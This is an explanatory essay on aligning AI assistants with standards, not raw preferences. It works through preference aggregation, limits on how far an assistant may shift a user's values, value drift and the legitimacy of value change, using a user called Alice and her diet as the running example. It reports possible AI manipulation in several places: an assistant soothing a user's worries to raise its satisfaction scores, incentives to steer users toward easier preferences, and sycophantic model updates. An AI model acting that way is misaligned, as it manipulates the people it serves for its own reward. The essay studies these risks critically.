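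"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles instead of people's preferences. It argues that developers already do something close to this. When annotators judge which of two answers is more harmless, they are usually assessing how well each answer meets a standard, not reporting which one they would like to receive. Their judgements are therefore evidence about that standard.

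A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what a person wants. If a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over an immediate request, but leaves those values free to change.

A good assistant might therefore remind Alice of her earlier instruction and ask whether anything has changed. If she insists, the right response depends on the assistant's role. Few people would expect a food-delivery app to refuse an order, but a dietitian whom Alice had asked to be strict might well object. A general-purpose assistant does both jobs, and the ideal doesn't specify which role should take priority.

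Rewarding a system for good assistance could give it a reason to prefer users who are easy to assist. To remove this context manipulation incentive, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system incomplete preferences. It would rank any two histories in which the user gives the same instructions at the same times, but not histories in which the instructions differ. Alice's assistant could then compare two healthy dinners, but not a week in which she keeps to her diet with one in which she drops it. It would therefore have no reason to talk her out of the diet. The researchers say it is unclear how to build such preferences into a system at scale.

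They want the people whom a system affects to negotiate its standards. The main alternative is to add up everyone's preferences, which has a theorem in its favour. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the AI and all the people satisfy the axioms of expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers x to y whenever everybody does, then its utility function must be

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

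where the weights w are fixed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's preferences often can't be compared on one scale, and that no developer able to build such a system would have an incentive to serve everybody impartially. Adding up answers to the wrong question can also mislead. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, but a fair agreement could still give the copyright holders a veto.

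When people can't agree, a system could follow the norms they would hypothetically agree to. If a choice hardly affects anyone else, each user could have a system that follows her own goals. Alice's lunch is such a choice, so her assistant would follow her goals, and it would again have to work out which of her requests to follow.

The new proxy is a prediction of what annotators would call good assistance, or of what people would agree to. Either can reproduce unjust norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators are insensitive to sexually demeaning images, systems trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. They propose that an existing norm should count only if developers can justify it to everyone it affects, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. Developers can also choose annotators from the groups most exposed to a harm, or give all the weight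 to whoever objects most strongly. These measures give people grounds to challenge an unjust norm, but developers still choose the annotators and write their questions.

Norms can also go out of date. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that words such as "helpfulness" change their meaning after developers train a system to follow norms that use them. For example, whether a person or a machine wrote a text became a live ethical question only once millions of people were using AI to write, so an older standard of honesty may not cover it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that aligning a system once is not enough and call for systems that adapt as norms evolve. Such a system needs a way to tell whether a norm has changed or many people are breaking it.

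### Limits on how far a system may change its user

In *Constructive Alignment*, presented at a workshop in January 2026, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran start from the view that AI systems can't avoid influencing what people want, so developers should control that influence. They divide preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Alice's craving belongs to the first layer and her diet to the second.

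Their model extends the Dynamic Reward MDP. At step t, the world is in state x_t, the person has preferences θ_t and beliefs b_t, and the AI takes action a_t. A further variable, m_t, describes how the system presents options and asks for input. The next step follows the rule

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t).

Separating m_t from a_t helps show whether Alice changed because of what the assistant recommended or because its menu listed burgers first. The system then tries to increase an estimate of her well-being over the whole period, subject to five constraints.

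| Constraint | What it requires | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of her preferences don't conflict too much over time | How far the choices favoured by each layer differ |
| Reflective endorsement | She doesn't look back on what happened with too much regret | Her judgement at the last step |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where a baseline policy would have taken them | The distance between the two predictions |
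| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences don't grow | The accuracy of her forecasts |
| Empowerment | The system keeps more options open for her when it is less sure what she wants | How much her actions affect what happens next |

Several of these would fail to stop an assistant that soothes Alice's worries about her health. Once she stops worrying, her craving no longer conflicts with her goals, so her preferences are coherent. If she is content at the end, she endorses what happened. Epistemic integrity doesn't help if she still knows that fast food is bad for her and has merely stopped minding. Most of the work therefore falls to bounded influence, which compares the assistant's policy π with a baseline policy π₀:

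Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Here d is a distance and E is an average over possible outcomes. One limit applies to Δ(t) at every step and another to its sum over all steps. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 measures how much Alice cares about her health. It stays at 0.8 under the baseline, but falls by 0.05 a week if the assistant soothes her. If the limit on Δ(t) is 0.12, the assistant may soothe her for two weeks but not for three.

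The formula compares averages, so it can miss a policy's influence. If a policy had an even chance of moving Alice to 1.0 or to 0.6, her average would still be 0.8 and Δ(t) would be zero, even though the policy was certain to change her. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence avoids this by comparing the probabilities of whole sequences of reward functions.

Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline, distance and limits to designers. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some cases and a human tutor in education. By analogy, comparing Alice's assistant with a human dietitian would permit more influence than comparing it with no assistant. The assistant also has to infer her preferences and beliefs from her behaviour and words, and the inferred state becomes the proxy. Measuring her preferences can change them, since asking Alice every week how much she cares about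 her health may make her care more.

Critics could call the whole approach paternalistic. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when someone's preferences reflect a harm such as addiction, and that intervening may be necessary to preserve that person's agency. They note that public health programmes already try to change people's preferences about smoking. But a company selling an assistant is not a public health service, and it would have to decide whether Alice's taste for burgers is an addiction or an ordinary pleasure.

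They reply that designers who shape preferences make such judgements anyway, and that a formal constraint at least makes the judgement explicit. They also want stricter requirements for systems with more influence. Their reply is a good argument for publishing the limits, but it doesn't establish that the company should set them.

### Loosening the assistant's hold when norms change

Tomašev and colleagues are concerned with the opposite danger, that assistants will hold people to values that no longer suit their society. Their equations include a set of values, E, that works best under current social conditions. For one user with values V and an assistant whose estimate of them is M,

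dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V) and dM/dt = λ(V − M),

where w is how fast the user learns from her surroundings. If E moves by v per step, her values end up lagging behind it by v(α + λ)/(λw). With the paper's default settings, α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, she is 40 steps behind. Without the assistant's pull she would be 20 steps behind.

The assistant's estimate is 50 steps behind. It lags her values by 10 steps, the same as it would with no pull or a stronger one. So a user who judges the assistant by how well it understands her would see no warning that a stronger pull was leaving both of them further behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of situation a trust trap.

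Assistants may even slow changes in norms. In an extended model, E responds to an outside force, such as new technology, and is also pulled towards the population's average values. If that pull is as strong as w, norms move at half the speed of the outside force when α = 0, and at a third of its speed when α = λ.

The proposed remedy is to vary the assistant's pull and its learning rate:

dα/dt = −ηα‖V − E‖² + κ(α_target − α) and λ(t) = λ_baseline + η_λ‖V − E‖².

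When the user is far from E, the assistant weakens its pull on her and updates its estimate of her values faster. Both return to normal as she catches up. In the simulation, weakening the pull was not enough by itself, because the estimate stayed near her old values and later drew her back towards them. The assistant still models the user and never adopts society's norms as its own target.

This works well for Alice if a new medicine makes fast food harmless and everyone else has already relaxed their diet. The assistant would stop holding her to a diet she no longer needs. But suppose healthy eating still suits her circumstances and she just has a craving. Her values are now far from E, so the assistant weakens the pull of its old estimate and quickly learns to order burgers. That estimate would have pulled her back towards E, but the rule depends only on her distance from E, not on the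 direction of the pull. A designer could correct this by weakening the pull only when the old estimate is further from E than she is.

That correction would still require measuring E, which the simulation takes as known. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would need proxy signals. For food, these could be medical guidelines or what other people order, and the two might conflict.

Norms can also change for the worse. The researchers acknowledge that their model can't distinguish useful change from harmful change, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that a stronger attachment to older values may sometimes protect people. They answer that E represents what is useful under current conditions, not what is right, and that resisting social change can be a moral necessity. Their assistant also doesn't push anyone towards E. But loosening the assistant's hold on users is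 itself a choice, and a designer would have to decide whether users should be free to follow a given change or might want help resisting it.

### Asking how the change came about

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a series of essays, argues that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The argument, which also appears in the workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, has two premises: people's values can change, and AI systems are increasingly able to change them. For Ammann, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happened, not on whether the new values are better.

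Suppose three people come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something and keeps going to concerts until he enjoys them. Another joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and coercion on its members. The third watches whatever a recommender system shows her and finds after a few weeks that she is obsessed. All three now have the same taste, but the first change seems legitimate, the second does not, and the third is hard to classify. A provisional test is how far each person directed the process and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

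The test gives Alice's assistant a reason to treat similar requests differently, depending on why her preference changed. If she relaxed her diet after talking to her doctor and thinking it over, the assistant should order the food. But if the assistant had soothed her worries because doing so raised her satisfaction scores, it should follow her earlier instruction. The scores in the examples of Bob and Diana don't account for why a preference changed.

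But Alice first asked the assistant to help her give up some of her freedom to change course. Refusing to order the burger restricts that freedom, while ordering it undoes a plan she made for herself. People sometimes choose such restrictions, for instance when they check into a clinic and hand over their car keys. A test that always favours the ability to stop would count against such choices.

A company applying the test would need to know whether a user chose the process, understood it and could have left. It might measure this by counting accepted consent forms and uses of a pause button. These are weak proxies, since even someone who uses a recommender app compulsively can close it. The company also designs the consent form, and could improve its figures by making the form easy to accept without reading.

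Measuring people's values can itself prevent those values from changing legitimately, because people tend to pay less attention to whatever a measure leaves out. An app that scores Alice's meals by salt and calories may lead her to turn down dinners with friends, so she may never find out how much she would have valued them. A system that optimises the score better makes such discoveries less likely.

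The obvious objection is that nobody has a working test of legitimacy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want a good assistant to allow acceptable changes in values, concede that it is not obvious which changes are acceptable. Defenders of the distinction can reply that clear cases exist even if the boundary is vague, and that legitimacy may come in degrees. That is enough to forbid an assistant to deceive its user into new tastes, but it gives much less guidance about an assistant that praises burgers every day for a year without deceiving the user.

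### Developers' written rules

Companies already publish documents on how their models should behave, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. According to Tomašev and colleagues, these documents set out objectives, prohibitions, rules and ways to resolve conflicts, and describe traits such as honesty and care. In a related training method, constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles. Outsiders can read and dispute written principles much more easily than the parameters of a reward model.

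Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, as Tomašev and colleagues quote it, contrasts rules with judgement. Rules are predictable and easier to evaluate, but can lead to poor outcomes "when followed rigidly". Judgement "can adapt to novel situations". A developer could write a rule that an assistant must wait 24 hours before dropping a commitment that its user asked it to enforce. Alice could rely on this rule, and testers could check whether the model obeyed it. But she would have to wait even if her doctor ended the diet. A model using judgement could make an exception, though Alice might then learn to get burgers by falsely claiming that her doctor had approved them.

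Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an approach based on judgement is, in principle, more robust to changing circumstances than one based on rules, but their simulations don't compare the two. The results would also depend heavily on the quality of the judgement, since a sycophantic model may find good reasons for whatever its user asks.

Written guidance works only if models follow it. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 but still released the sycophantic GPT-4o update a year later. Naveed and Fain found that instructions in a prompt can help when they told a model to put accuracy before agreement. But that was a direct instruction about facts, so the result is only indirect evidence of how a model trained on a long document would weigh a user's health against her wishes.

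An assistant could also fail Alice simply because her first instruction is no longer in its context, so it orders the fast food she later asks for without weighing the two requests against each other. She gave that instruction much earlier, and the software may since have replaced that part of the conversation with a summary. In Chen's experiments, such summaries increased violations of an organisation's own rules far more than violations of general safety norms, and a personal rule about burgers is more like an organisation's rule.

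A document that models follow closely may erode differences between communities. When Tomašev and colleagues added a set of developer-defined values to their model, these values drew users towards a common centre and made subcultures less distinct, even when people had little influence on one another. An assistant with a single idea of healthy eating might discourage a religious fast. The researchers suggest that principles could vary with context. The developer would then have to decide which differences between communities the principles should recognise, and the assistant would have to work out which community's principles apply to Alice.
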